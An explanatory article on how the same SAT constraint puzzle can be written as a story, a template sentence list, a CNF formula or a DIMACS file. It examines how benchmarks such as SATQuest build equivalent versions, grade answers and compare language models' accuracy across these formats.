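# Natural-language and formal versions of the same logic puzzle: what accuracy gaps reveal about language models

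## One puzzle written as a story, a list and a formula

Solving a constraint puzzle means finding a set of yes-or-no decisions that meets every condition on a list. Seating plans and timetables are examples, and *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) adds network configuration, Sudoku and the planning of robot movements. Researchers give such puzzles to large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots, to test how well they reason. The same puzzle can be written as a story about people, a list of plain sentences, or rows of numbers in a file meant for other software. The solutions are the same in every version, but the share of puzzles that a model gets right often changes with the wording.

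Two words keep the puzzle and its wording apart. An instance is one particular puzzle, with its own conditions and solutions, however somebody words it. A format is the way of writing it down. Here is a small instance in story format:

> Maya is considering three dinner guests: Ana and Ben, who are married, and their neighbour Cleo. She has promised her mother that at least one of the couple will be there. Ana is shy and will come only if Cleo comes too. Ben and Cleo fell out over a fence last spring and refuse to sit at the same table. Maya also wants music after the meal, and since only Ana and Cleo play the piano, at least one of them must come. Who comes to dinner?

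Without the fence and the piano, four conditions remain:

1. Ana comes or Ben comes, or both.
2. Ana does not come or Cleo comes, or both.
3. Ben does not come or Cleo does not come, or both.
4. Ana comes or Cleo comes, or both.

The second sentence sounds odd, but it means the same as "if Ana comes, Cleo comes", since each is violated only if Ana comes without Cleo. A list like this is a template rendering, meaning that a fixed rule turns each condition into one sentence and can be reversed to recover the condition. The story is free narrative, and no such rule can recover the conditions from it.

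Logicians shorten the list further. They give each open question a variable, here x₁ for "Ana comes", x₂ for "Ben comes" and x₃ for "Cleo comes", and each variable is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, so x₃ and ¬x₃ ("Cleo does not come") are both literals. A clause is a set of literals of which at least one must be true. The sign ∨ stands for this inclusive "or", and ∧ stands for "and". The whole dinner party then fits on one line:

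(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₃)

A formula like this, written as a list of clauses that must all hold, is in conjunctive normal form (CNF). Any formula in this true-or-false logic has an equivalent in CNF, which is one reason the programs that solve such puzzles, called SAT (satisfiability) solvers, take CNF as input.

Solvers read CNF from a plain-text file in a format called DIMACS, after the research centre at Rutgers University that proposed it for a programming challenge. The dinner party looks like this:

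```
c 1 = Ana, 2 = Ben, 3 = Cleo
p cnf 3 4
1 2 0
-1 3 0
-2 -3 0
1 3 0
```

A line that begins with "c" is a comment, which solvers skip. The line that begins with "p" shows that the formula is in CNF and has 3 variables and 4 clauses. Every number after that is a literal, except 0, which marks the end of a clause. A 3 means that Cleo comes, and a minus sign means "not", so -3 means that she stays away. There are no signs for "or" and "and", so a reader has to know that "or" joins the numbers within a clause and "and" joins the clauses. The guests' names appear only in the comment line, which is optional.

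The original specification, DIMACS's *Satisfiability Suggested Format* (1993), gave line breaks no meaning. Its sample file contains the row "4 0 2", which holds one complete clause, ended by the 0, and the first half of the next. The current rules in *Benchmarks*, from the SAT Competition for solver programs, are stricter. The closing 0 must be on the same line as its clause, the header counts must be exact, and no clause may contain both a variable and its negation, because such a clause is always true.

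Published test sets apply the same idea to hundreds or thousands of instances. *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a CNF formula and has a language model invent a scene for it, such as three musicians who may each play jazz or rock, and then turn the clauses into conditions of the story one at a time. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses fixed sentence patterns, and one of its themes is a social gathering with guests who do or do not get along. *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents each instance in four ways: in logical symbols, as a DIMACS file, and as two stories about friends' cookie preferences.

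### Solving the dinner party by hand

An assignment gives a value to the variables, and a complete assignment gives one to all of them. For three guests there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete assignments, few enough to check one by one:

| Who comes | First condition broken |
|---|---|
| nobody | 1 |
| Cleo | 1 |
| Ben | 4 |
| Ben and Cleo | 3 |
| Ana | 2 |
| Ana and Ben | 2 |
| Ana and Cleo | none |
| all three | 3 |

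Ana and Cleo come, Ben stays at home, and nothing else works. A formula with at least one such assignment is satisfiable.

Checking every row soon becomes impractical because each added variable doubles the table. Thirty guests would need more than a billion rows. Solvers therefore use a more efficient search, which *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008) describes in detail. Solving the dinner party puzzle involves all the basic steps of this search.

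Suppose Ana stays at home. Nothing in the puzzle requires this yet, so it is a decision, a guess the solver may have to undo. Condition 1 now has only one literal left that could make it true, so Ben must come. Solvers find forced values like this with what Marques-Silva and colleagues call the unit clause rule, under which the last literal of a clause must be true when all the others are false. Since Ben is coming, condition 3 forces Cleo to stay away. With neither Ana nor Cleo there, every literal in condition 4 is false, and the solver has reached a conflict.

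The solver then goes back to its last decision and tries the other value, a step called backtracking. So Ana comes. Condition 2 forces Cleo to come, and condition 3 then forces Ben to stay away. Each condition now has a true literal, so the search ends after one guess and one correction. Modern solvers also analyse each conflict and add a clause that rules out its cause, as Aalto University's *Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) SAT solvers* explains. In the dinner party puzzle, the added clause would be the single literal x₁, which means that Ana has to come.

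Adding a fifth condition, "if Ana comes, so does Ben", makes the puzzle unsolvable. The condition becomes the clause (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) in the formula and the row "-1 2 0" in the file, whose header changes to "p cnf 3 5". The only guest list that met the first four conditions breaks the fifth, so the formula is unsatisfiable. This can also be proved without a table, by following the consequences of each choice. If Ana comes, Ben comes, so Cleo does not, so Ana does not. If Ana does not come, Ben comes, so Cleo does not, so Ana does. Es-sebbani and colleagues build their puzzles on this pattern. If no clause has more than two literals, a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when some variable implies its own negation, through a chain of clauses, and the negation implies the variable in the same way.

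Chains like these let a computer easily solve even large puzzles with two literals per clause. With three literals per clause the problem becomes NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Solvers handle many large instances well, but they may have to work through many decisions and conflicts first. Plain backtracking can declare a formula unsatisfiable only after exhausting both values of its first decision.

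One can ask a solver or a language model for a verdict or a witness. The verdict is the answer "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", and the witness is a full assignment that anybody can check against every clause. Under the rules in SAT Competition's *Output Format*, a solver given the four-clause dinner party would print "s SATISFIABLE" for the verdict and "v 1 -2 3 0" for the witness, in the same notation as the input. For the five-clause version it would print "s UNSATISFIABLE". No witness exists in that case, and the solver has to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

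### What a model has to do, and how each part can fail

A solver receives the puzzle already written as clauses. A language model given the dinner party as text must first parse it, recovering the exact conditions from the wording. It must then search for an assignment that meets them, or establish that there is none. Engineers sometimes assign these two steps to different systems. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) examines an arrangement in which the model only translates the puzzle into a program or a formal notation, a step called formalisation, and a solver does the search.

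The story encourages a model to use what it learned in training about marriages, quarrels and shy people. Sometimes this helps. Anyone who knows what shyness is will understand that Ana depends on Cleo and will not reverse condition 2, whereas the row "-1 3 0" gives no such help. In other places the model has to ignore this knowledge, because the puzzle consists only of the stated conditions.

Each of these jobs can go wrong on the dinner party. In parsing, a model might read the row "-2 -3 0" as "Ben stays away and Cleo stays away", although the format means "or". Condition 1 then requires Ana, and condition 2 requires Cleo, whom the misread row has excluded, so the model concludes that the puzzle is unsatisfiable. The preprint *SATQuest* (2025) includes a transcript in which DeepSeek-R1 makes the same mistake with what was left of a DIMACS clause. A model can also misread the sentences.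 If it takes "Ana or Cleo" in the fourth condition to mean one of them but not both, the puzzle again has no solution.

Now suppose that the model reads all four conditions correctly but adds the assumption that Ben comes if Ana does, because they are married and couples usually go to dinner together. The story never states this. It is the fifth condition from above, and it makes the puzzle unsatisfiable. *Know Your Limits* (2026) documents the same kind of error in legal reasoning, where models that translated texts into logic added obligations and assumptions of harm that were not in the source.

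A model can make a search error even when it interprets all four conditions correctly and adds none of its own. For example, it tries the dinner without Ana, finds a conflict at condition 4, and answers "unsatisfiable" without trying the dinner with her.

So a misread "or", an assumption about married couples and an unfinished search all lead to the same wrong verdict. Asking for a witness helps a little. If the model answers "Ben comes alone", the table shows that condition 4 fails, but the witness alone does not show why the model made the mistake. The model may have missed that condition when it read the puzzle. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) lists silently dropping one or two constraints as one of the ways models mistranslate long problem descriptions. Or the model may have had all four conditions and never checked its guess against the last one.

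### Why the same solutions can bring different scores

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 puzzle instances written as formulas, but only 60 of the same 100 written as stories. This difference of 20 percentage points is a format gap. If the two versions really are equivalent, they have the same variables, clauses and solutions, so the logic of the puzzles cannot explain the gap.

The most obvious explanation for an accuracy gap between formats is parsing, since the conditions may be harder to recover from one wording than from another. Knowledge may also contribute, because the story has a married couple in it and the formula does not. Search performance can differ too, even though the search problem is the same in every format. A language model works through a puzzle by writing text, often in the wording it was given, and it may well lose track sooner among long sentences about guests than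 among short symbols. All three causes can therefore contribute to a format gap, and separating them takes further comparisons.

Comparing accuracy across formats requires scoring that doesn't depend on the format, which is easier to achieve with constraint puzzles than with most tests of reasoning. A solver determines the correct verdict once per instance from the CNF, and that verdict applies to the story, the list and the file. Checking a witness is even simpler, because a short program can substitute the values and look for a true literal in every clause. Zhao and colleagues check answers this way with PySAT, a software library for SAT solving. They accept any assignment that works, so a model isn't penalised for finding a different solution from the solver's. Wei and colleagues, however, use a language model, GPT-4o, to judge the explanations that accompany the verdicts, and they had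 people check a sample of its judgements. Such a judge might itself handle formulas better than stories, which would distort the measured gap between formats.

The solver's answers deserve this trust because others can check them too. The contest rules in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) disqualify any solver that outputs a wrong assignment or reports "unsatisfiable" on an instance known to have a solution.

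The check is weaker on unsatisfiable instances, where there is no satisfying assignment to check and only the model's verdict can be graded. The correct answer for the five-clause dinner party is "unsatisfiable". A model that gave this answer because it misread the "or", assumed that couples arrive together, or gave up after the first conflict would still get full marks.

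## Making equivalent versions and comparing scores fairly

An accuracy gap between formats is informative only if the two versions are the same puzzle and the model is tested on both under the same conditions. Neither is easy to guarantee. One misplaced "not" changes a puzzle's solutions, and a cap on answer length can lower the score on the natural-language version even when the model interprets it correctly.

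### Filling in a fixed template

The safest way to produce a story is to have a program fill in sentence templates. *SATQuest* uses stories about a chef who bakes one kind of cookie for each variable. A kind is crunchy if its variable is true and chewy if false. Each clause becomes one of the chef's friends, and its literals become the cookies on that friend's list.

The benchmark has two formats of this sort. In Story, the list contains cookies that the friend wants, and she will be happy if the chef bakes at least one of them. In DualStory, the list is a combination that she dislikes, and she will be unhappy only if the chef bakes all of it. An instance from the paper's appendix, with the cookie names shortened, looks like this:

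| Clause | Friend | Story: wants | DualStory: dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃ | Aquila | crunchy comet, chewy moon, crunchy nebula | chewy comet + crunchy moon + chewy nebula |
| ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃ | Borealis | chewy comet, crunchy moon, crunchy nebula | crunchy comet + chewy moon + chewy nebula |
| x₁ ∨ x₂ | Cygnus | crunchy comet, crunchy moon | chewy comet + chewy moon |
| ¬x₃ | Draco | chewy nebula | crunchy nebula |

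Draco's wish requires the nebula to be chewy. Aquila and Borealis can then both be happy only if the other two cookies have the same texture, and Cygnus's wish rules out both being chewy. So the comet and the moon are crunchy, and the model has to give this answer as the string 110, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

Es-sebbani and colleagues wrote six reversible templates that can phrase the same clause in terms of letters, teams, guests, room lights, locked doors or plain logical statements. In the team template, true means the Red team and false means the Blue team. If a stands for Ana and b for Ben, the clause ¬a ∨ b becomes "either Ana is on the Blue team or Ben is on the Red team".

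A template prevents inconsistent errors from one clause to the next, but a mistake in the template spoils every puzzle that uses it.

### Having a model write the story

Template stories are stiff, and a reader who works out the pattern of one line can predict the others. To get less predictable prose, Es-sebbani and colleagues gave a language model two statements at a time, such as "the butler is innocent" and "the detective is the murderer", and had it write a short paragraph conveying that at least one of them was true, in the style of a spy, heist or detective story.

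A model can make mistakes here that a template cannot, so a validator, also a language model, checks each paragraph. It identifies the two characters the paragraph is about, then determines whether the paragraph affirms or denies the statement about each. If the clause it recovers differs from the original, the writing model rewrites the paragraph. After three failed attempts, a template sentence replaces the paragraph.

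Of the clauses, 95.4% passed on the first attempt, 3.3% became template sentences, and the remaining 1.3% passed on a later attempt. The template sentences are correct, but they make the story a little easier to read. A story with 75 clauses would contain two or three of them on average.

This validator recovers the two statements and their signs, but neither step, as the paper describes them, tests the word that joins the statements. A paragraph in which the butler is innocent *and* the detective is the murderer could pass even if "and" is the wrong connective.

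The validator may also make the measured gap too small. It keeps only the paragraphs that a model can decode one at a time, so the remaining stories are probably easier to parse than model-written prose in general.

### Checking whole puzzles with a solver and with people

Wei and colleagues, whose 2,100 puzzles also come from a language model, check each puzzle as a whole. GPT-4o first compares the conditions with the formula and looks for additions and omissions. A model then translates the conditions back into a formula, and a solver checks whether the new formula is satisfiable. They keep a puzzle only if GPT-4o finds no discrepancy and the solver's result matches its result for the original formula.

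Matching verdicts are weak evidence of equivalence. Suppose a storyteller reverses the second condition of the dinner party, so that Cleo comes only if Ana does. The puzzle is still satisfiable, so it passes the solver's check, but it now has three solutions instead of one: Ana alone, Ana with Ben, and Ana with Cleo. A model that reads the faulty story correctly and answers "Ana alone" would get no credit for its witness, because the witness is still checked against the original clauses.

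A solver could also catch this error. Two formulas are equivalent if each implies every clause of the other. To test whether a formula implies a clause, a solver looks for an assignment that satisfies the formula but violates the clause. Here the original clause is "Ana does not come or Cleo comes", which is false if Ana comes without Cleo. The reversed story allows that, so the solver finds a guest list showing that the two versions are not equivalent.

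Wei and colleagues also had people check a sample of 100 examples. The checkers found that the background and the meaning of the variables matched the formula in every case, and that the translation from clauses to conditions was 97% accurate. In one error, the clause meant that if Dr. Brown has project 0, Dr. Brown also has project 1, but the condition in the story mistakenly began with "If Dr. Brown is not assigned project 0".

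How serious this is depends on whether the 97% refers to whole puzzles or individual clauses. Whole puzzles are more likely, since the sample consisted of 100 "examples". In that case, three of the 100 puzzles contained an error, and the rate for the whole collection is probably between about 1% and 9%. If 3% of clauses were wrong instead, a puzzle with the average 20.6 clauses would have only about a 53% chance of being entirely correct, assuming independent errors.

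### Wordings that change the puzzle

DualStory shows how easily a version can stop being equivalent. By De Morgan's law, an "or" statement is false exactly when all its parts are false, so the clause x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃ fails only if ¬x₁, x₂ and ¬x₃ all hold. A list of dislikes is therefore equivalent to the clause only if it contains the opposite of every literal. In the table above, which follows this rule, Aquila wants a crunchy comet and dislikes a chewy one.

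The example in the main text of *SATQuest* breaks the rule. In it, Alice will be unhappy only if she gets crunchy choco, chewy vanilla and crunchy peanut, the same cookies that make her happy in the example for Story. The example labels crunchy choco as x₁, so crunchy still stands for true. On this reading, the sentence expresses the clause ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃, which is the original clause with every sign reversed.

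The sentence is wrong because crunchy doesn't stand for false in DualStory. Appendix B describes a swap in the step that turns literals into phrases, so x₁ appears as a chewy cookie on the list of dislikes. The meanings of the cookies don't change, and 110 is the right answer to both versions in the table. The full prompts in the appendices all contain the swap, so the mistake seems to be confined to the illustration.

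If the reversed signs had reached the prompts, a test of verdicts would not have revealed the error. Reversing every sign in a formula flips every value in each solution, so the cookie puzzle would have the solution 001 instead of 110 but would still be satisfiable. Only a test of witnesses would reveal the error, because a model that read the story correctly would keep failing.

Both cookie formats also have a subtler problem, which is that their wording gives only a sufficient condition for happiness. "Happy if" means that Aquila is happy if the chef bakes something from her list, but she might be happy anyway. "Unhappy only if" is logically the same, since it guarantees happiness when the disliked combination is incomplete and leaves the other case open. Read literally, both wordings allow every friend to be happy even when the formula is unsatisfiable. The puzzle needs "if and only if".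 Most readers will assume this, particularly when the task is to find a recipe that *makes* everyone happy, but a model that took the wording strictly would lose points on the stories and none on the formulas.

Everyday "or" can also cause trouble. Somebody who offers "tea or coffee" usually means one but not both, and "either ... or" strengthens that impression. The team template and conditions in the puzzles of Wei and colleagues use "either ... or". The cookie stories use "at least one", which clearly allows both.

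Stories can also omit a condition because everybody takes it for granted. Suppose Ana can sit on chair a, b or c. In CNF, one clause gives her a chair and three more keep her from sitting on two at once:

(a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c)

Few storytellers would mention the last three. If only the formula states them, a reader of the story has to supply them from common knowledge. The team template similarly assumes that nobody can be on both teams. Without that assumption, putting everybody on both would satisfy every sentence.

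Readers may also add a limit that the formula lacks. Detective stories usually have one murderer, yet a formula about suspects may require two. Wei and colleagues guard against this by telling the model in the prompt to treat all variables as independent decisions. Options are mutually exclusive only if a condition makes them so, and the musicians in their example may play jazz, rock, both or neither.

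If the model's reasoning is otherwise sound, these errors have predictable effects. An extra condition can only remove solutions, so it may cause a false "unsatisfiable" but doesn't change the verdict on an instance that has no solution. A missing condition can only add solutions, so the model may label an unsatisfiable puzzle satisfiable or give a solution that violates the missing condition. Reporting accuracy separately for satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances therefore helps to show whether the wording is at fault.

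### Keeping the other conditions the same

Length is hard to equalise. The puzzles of Wei and colleagues average 554.9 words, or about 27 words per clause, whereas a DIMACS row with three literals has only four numbers. An accuracy gap between two such formats could come from the story or from the amount of text. One remedy is to pad the shorter version with neutral text, which DIMACS allows in comment lines.

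Es-sebbani and colleagues use a related control for formula size. They compare 75 clauses with 75 clauses plus 25 irrelevant ones, and with 100 clauses of the original kind. This helps separate the effect of a longer text from that of a larger problem.

Shuffling the clauses also changed accuracy significantly in every family of puzzles that Es-sebbani and colleagues tested, and in one family accuracy rose. A writer who rearranges the conditions to suit a story therefore makes the two versions differ in order as well as language. The cookie templates keep the clauses in order, and the sample command on the *SATQuest* software page leaves shuffling off.

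*SATQuest* uses the same answer format for every version of a puzzle: a single digit for a verdict and a string with one digit per variable for a witness. A program can grade all the answers in the same way, but they are not equally easy to write. A model that has read a formula only has to list the values of x₁, x₂ and x₃, while one that has read a story has to remember that the comet comes first and translate each texture into a digit.

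The story prompts in the appendix never state that crunchy counts as 1. They end with a request for a satisfying assignment "for the formula", although the story contains no formula. A figure in the paper has a more natural wording, in which the model helps the chef find a recipe. A model that solved the puzzle but took chewy as 1 would answer 001 and get no points. It would be fairer to also let models answer by naming the cookies, and have a program convert their answers.

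Models also need enough tokens, the words and pieces of words that they read and write, to work through a puzzle. If a model restates each condition before using it, a story takes more tokens than a formula, so the same limit is tighter for the story. In *SATQuest*, models without special training in reasoning had a limit of 16,384 tokens, while reasoning models ran with their default settings, so it is risky to compare one model's format gap with another's.

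Some answers break off at the length limit or contain no usable verdict. Es-sebbani and colleagues count all of these as wrong and report how often each model ran out of room. Phi-4-reasoning-plus often did, even on puzzles of moderate size. The grading prompt of Wei and colleagues is more lenient towards gaps in a witness, because the judging model assumes that any variable the explanation doesn't mention is false. No such rule is neutral when stories lead to more incomplete answers than formulas do, so researchers should report how many answers were incomplete in each format.

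A result from one story template may depend on that template. *SATQuest* acknowledges that it did not test paraphrases systematically. It reports that several models score higher on formulas than on stories across several tasks, and suggests that phrasing is therefore not the only reason for the gap. But all the models read the same phrasing, so a flaw in it could lower all their story scores. Es-sebbani and colleagues used six templates and three narrative styles in their experiments, which protects better against this problem.

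### Lucky guesses

A coin toss gets half of all verdicts right, and this makes format gaps look smaller than they are. If a model really solves a share s of the instances and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is

s + (1 − s)/2.

Suppose a model solves 80% of the formulas and 40% of the stories, and guesses on the rest with a 50% chance of being right. Its expected scores are 90% and 70%, so a true difference of 40 points shrinks to 20.

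However, models can favor one answer when they guess. Es-sebbani and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B called 88.3% of their unsatisfiable instances satisfiable. If a cheerful story made a model even more likely to answer "satisfiable", its accuracy on satisfiable stories would rise without its reasoning improving.

*SATQuest* makes guessing less effective by pairing each satisfiable formula with a similar unsatisfiable one and giving credit only if the model classifies both correctly. Random guessing then succeeds a quarter of the time, and a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

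Witnesses are much harder to guess. The cookie puzzle has one solution among eight assignments, and a puzzle with 16 variables and one solution has 65,536 assignments. Guessing is easier when there are many solutions. In one family of formulas that Es-sebbani and colleagues built, some variables are free and determine all the others, so f free variables give 2ᶠ solutions. With ten variables, five of them free, a random assignment has a 1 in 32 chance of being a solution.

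A witness gap on satisfiable instances is therefore better evidence than a verdict gap, if the grading is sound. In the puzzles of Wei and colleagues, the judging model has to extract the assignment from an explanation. People who checked its judgements agreed with 93% of them. Its main error was incomplete extraction, which sometimes led it to reject sound reasoning.

### Comparing the formats instance by instance

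Equivalent versions have a statistical advantage, because each instance can serve as its own control. In this invented example, a model attempts 100 instances as formulas and again as stories:

| | Story right | Story wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Formula right** | 60 | 20 |
| **Formula wrong** | 5 | 15 |

The model solves 80 of the 100 instances as formulas and 65 as stories, so the format gap is 15 points. It solves 60 in both formats and 15 in neither, so only the other 25, the discordant instances, show which format is easier. Of these, it solves 20 only as formulas and 5 only as stories.

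If the format made no difference, each discordant instance would be equally likely to favor either format, like a coin toss. The probability of at least 20 heads in 25 tosses is 68,406 / 2²⁵, or about 0.002. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to a p-value of about 0.004. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. A standard test that treated the scores as results from two unrelated sets of 100 puzzles would give about 0.02.

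The same gap can rest on weaker evidence. If the model solved 45 instances in both formats, 35 only as formulas and 20 only as stories, the totals would again be 80 and 65. But the p-value would be about 0.06, because the instances solved in only one format are split more evenly between the two. Researchers should therefore publish all four counts (both formats, formulas only, stories only and neither), or at least the model's answers to each instance so that others can count them.

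The size of the gap can be uncertain even when the p-value is small. In the first table, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 24 points. The p-value also doesn't account for incomplete answers. Suppose the model hit the token limit on 10 of the 35 stories and 2 of the 20 formulas it failed. With a higher limit, it might have solved 65 to 75 stories and 80 to 82 formulas, so the gap could be anywhere from 5 to 17 points.

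Some discordant instances result from chance alone. Most models choose their words partly at random, so they may solve a puzzle on one attempt and fail on the next, even if the text is identical. Running each format twice shows how many instances switch between solved and failed for this reason. The accuracy figures for the separate formats in *SATQuest* come from a single run per model. With 140 pairs of formulas, a witness score near 50% has a margin of error of about ±8 points.

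Different wordings of the same instance should not be counted as separate instances. Es-sebbani and colleagues present ten formulas in six templates, giving 60 prompts per setting, but a formula that is hard in one template is likely to be hard in all six. If the six results always agreed, treating them as independent would make the margin of error look about 2.4 times smaller than it is. The researchers avoid this by combining the results for each formula across its wordings before testing for significance.

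Fair comparisons also account for the number of tests. The results in *SATQuest* cover nine models, five tasks and three formats that can be compared with mathematical notation, which makes 135 possible comparisons. Even if format had no effect, about seven of these would be expected to be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. When Es-sebbani and colleagues vary the difficulty settings of their puzzles, they apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

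## Accuracy on formulas, DIMACS files and short stories

*SATQuest* has the fullest comparison of formats for the same SAT instances. Zhao and colleagues gave nine language models each puzzle as a formula, a DIMACS file and two kinds of cookie story. Most models did best on formulas and lost accuracy on the stories, some by a third or more. The strongest model did about equally well on all four formats.

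### The puzzles and the five tasks

The test set has 140 pairs of formulas, ten for each size from 3 to 16 variables. Each formula has four clauses per variable, so the smallest have 12 clauses and the largest 64. To make a pair, a program draws sets of random clauses until a solver finds one that is unsatisfiable. It then flips the signs of literals at random until the formula becomes satisfiable. The two formulas in a pair have the same number of literals and almost the same structure, so a model can't tell them apart by length or general appearance.

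Each model attempted five tasks on each pair of formulas in every format, without tools or worked examples. In the verdict task, it had to judge correctly whether each of the two formulas was satisfiable. In the witness task, it had to find a solution to the satisfiable formula. The other three tasks used the unsatisfiable formula, and the five-clause dinner party can illustrate them.

MaxSAT, short for maximum satisfiability, means finding an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. No guest list meets all five conditions of the dinner party, but a list of Ana and Cleo meets four, as do five other lists. A minimal correction subset is a set of clauses whose removal makes the formula satisfiable, where keeping any one of them would leave it unsatisfiable. At the dinner party, dropping any single condition is enough, so each condition on its own is a correct answer. A minimal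 unsatisfiable subset is a set of clauses that cannot all be satisfied together, but could be if any one were removed. For the dinner party, this subset contains all five conditions. The model marks its choice with one digit per clause, so 00001 selects the fifth condition and 11111 selects all five.

The paper has a heatmap with a separate accuracy for every model, task and format. Averaging the nine models gives these figures:

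| Task | Formula | DIMACS | Story | DualStory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on both formulas | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Finding a solution | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| MaxSAT | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Minimal correction subset | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Minimal unsatisfiable subset | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Accuracy is highest on formulas in every row, though only slightly in the last one. That row is weak evidence about formats, because the task is too hard for these models in any wording. The best score on it in the heatmap is 0.19.

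### Finding a solution

On the witness task, where lucky guesses matter least, the models reached these accuracies:

| Model | Formula | DIMACS | Story | DualStory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
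| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are reasoning models, trained to work through a long chain of steps before answering. The two "Distill" models are smaller models trained on text generated by DeepSeek-R1. The remaining four had no such training.

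QwQ-32B has the largest gap. It solved about 119 of the 140 puzzles as formulas and about 55 as stories. The margin of error is about 8 points for a single accuracy and about 12 for the difference between two, if they are treated as independent. The Story gaps of QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and the larger Distill model all exceed that margin, ranging from 18 to 46 points. The paper gives only totals, so a more precise paired test isn't possible.

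The DIMACS gaps are smaller. DeepSeek-R1 loses 9 points, which could be chance, and QwQ-32B loses 10, which is borderline. The results for all nine models together are better evidence, because each model's average over the five tasks is lower on DIMACS than on formulas. If the two formats were equally hard and the models were independent, all nine gaps would fall in the same direction only once in 256 cases. The models aren't independent, since they attempted the same puzzles and several are related, so the evidence is weaker than that number suggests. Still, DIMACS seems to lower most models' accuracy a little.

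Badly formed answers could also create a gap, and Zhao and colleagues report how often each model answered in the required form. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B did so at least 99% of the time on this task in all four formats, so their gaps come from wrong solutions. About 5% of o3-mini's answers to formulas were malformed, but none of its answers to Story puzzles were. Among its well-formed answers, accuracy is about 0.90 in both formats, so the apparent advantage of stories disappears.

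The smaller Distill model produced a well-formed answer to only 49% of the formulas and 30% of the Story puzzles. About 65% of its well-formed answers were correct for the formulas, and about 10% for the Story puzzles.

### Whether every model does best on formulas

In the *SATQuest* heatmap, seven of the nine models do best on formulas when accuracy is averaged over the five tasks. However, o3-mini does best on Story (0.59 against 0.56) and DeepSeek-V3-0324 does best on DualStory (0.21 against 0.18). These two results contradict the paper's text, where *SATQuest* says that all models perform best on formulas.

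Both exceptions come from the verdict task. Without it, o3-mini averages 0.54 on both formulas and Story, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 stays between 0.16 and 0.18 in every format. So two of the nine models are not clearly more accurate on formulas, but the exceptions are not evidence that either model solves puzzles better as stories.

Some overall scores in the text also appear to be wrong, because they disagree with the paper's own charts. The text gives GPT-4.1 an overall accuracy of 0.38, DeepSeek-V3-0324 0.36 and the larger Distill model 0.39, while the bar chart shows 0.26, 0.18 and 0.36. Averaging the heatmap scores reproduces the bar chart for all nine models. The text's evidence that large models without reasoning training are competitive is the higher numbers, but the bar chart shows those models far behind DeepSeek-R1, which scores 0.42.

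Zhao and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3-0324 as less sensitive to format than DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They suggest this is because the first two sometimes rewrite a DIMACS file as a formula before solving it, while the reasoning models tend to work on the raw numbers and misread them. The heatmap fits this account for DIMACS, where GPT-4.1 loses only 2 points, but not for stories. When the task is to find a solution, GPT-4.1's accuracy on stories is a third lower than on formulas (0.36 against 0.54), while DeepSeek-R1's is a quarter lower. DeepSeek-V3-0324 is stable, but it solves only 32% of the formulas, so its accuracy has less room to fall.

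### How the wording shifts verdicts

An appendix splits the verdict task into satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. For four of the models, the shares of correct verdicts are:

| Model | Formula: sat. | Formula: unsat. | Story: sat. | Story: unsat. | DualStory: sat. | DualStory: unsat. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
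| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

DeepSeek-R1 is equally accurate on satisfiable instances whether they are written as formulas or as Story puzzles. Its lower overall accuracy on Story puzzles comes entirely from the unsatisfiable instances, about half of which it gets wrong. The loophole in "happy if" is unlikely to be the main cause, although it would produce this kind of error in a model that took the wording strictly. "Unhappy only if" in DualStory leaves the same loophole, yet DeepSeek-R1 gets 75% of the unsatisfiable instances right there. o3-mini is also more accurate on unsatisfiable Story puzzles than on unsatisfiable formulas.

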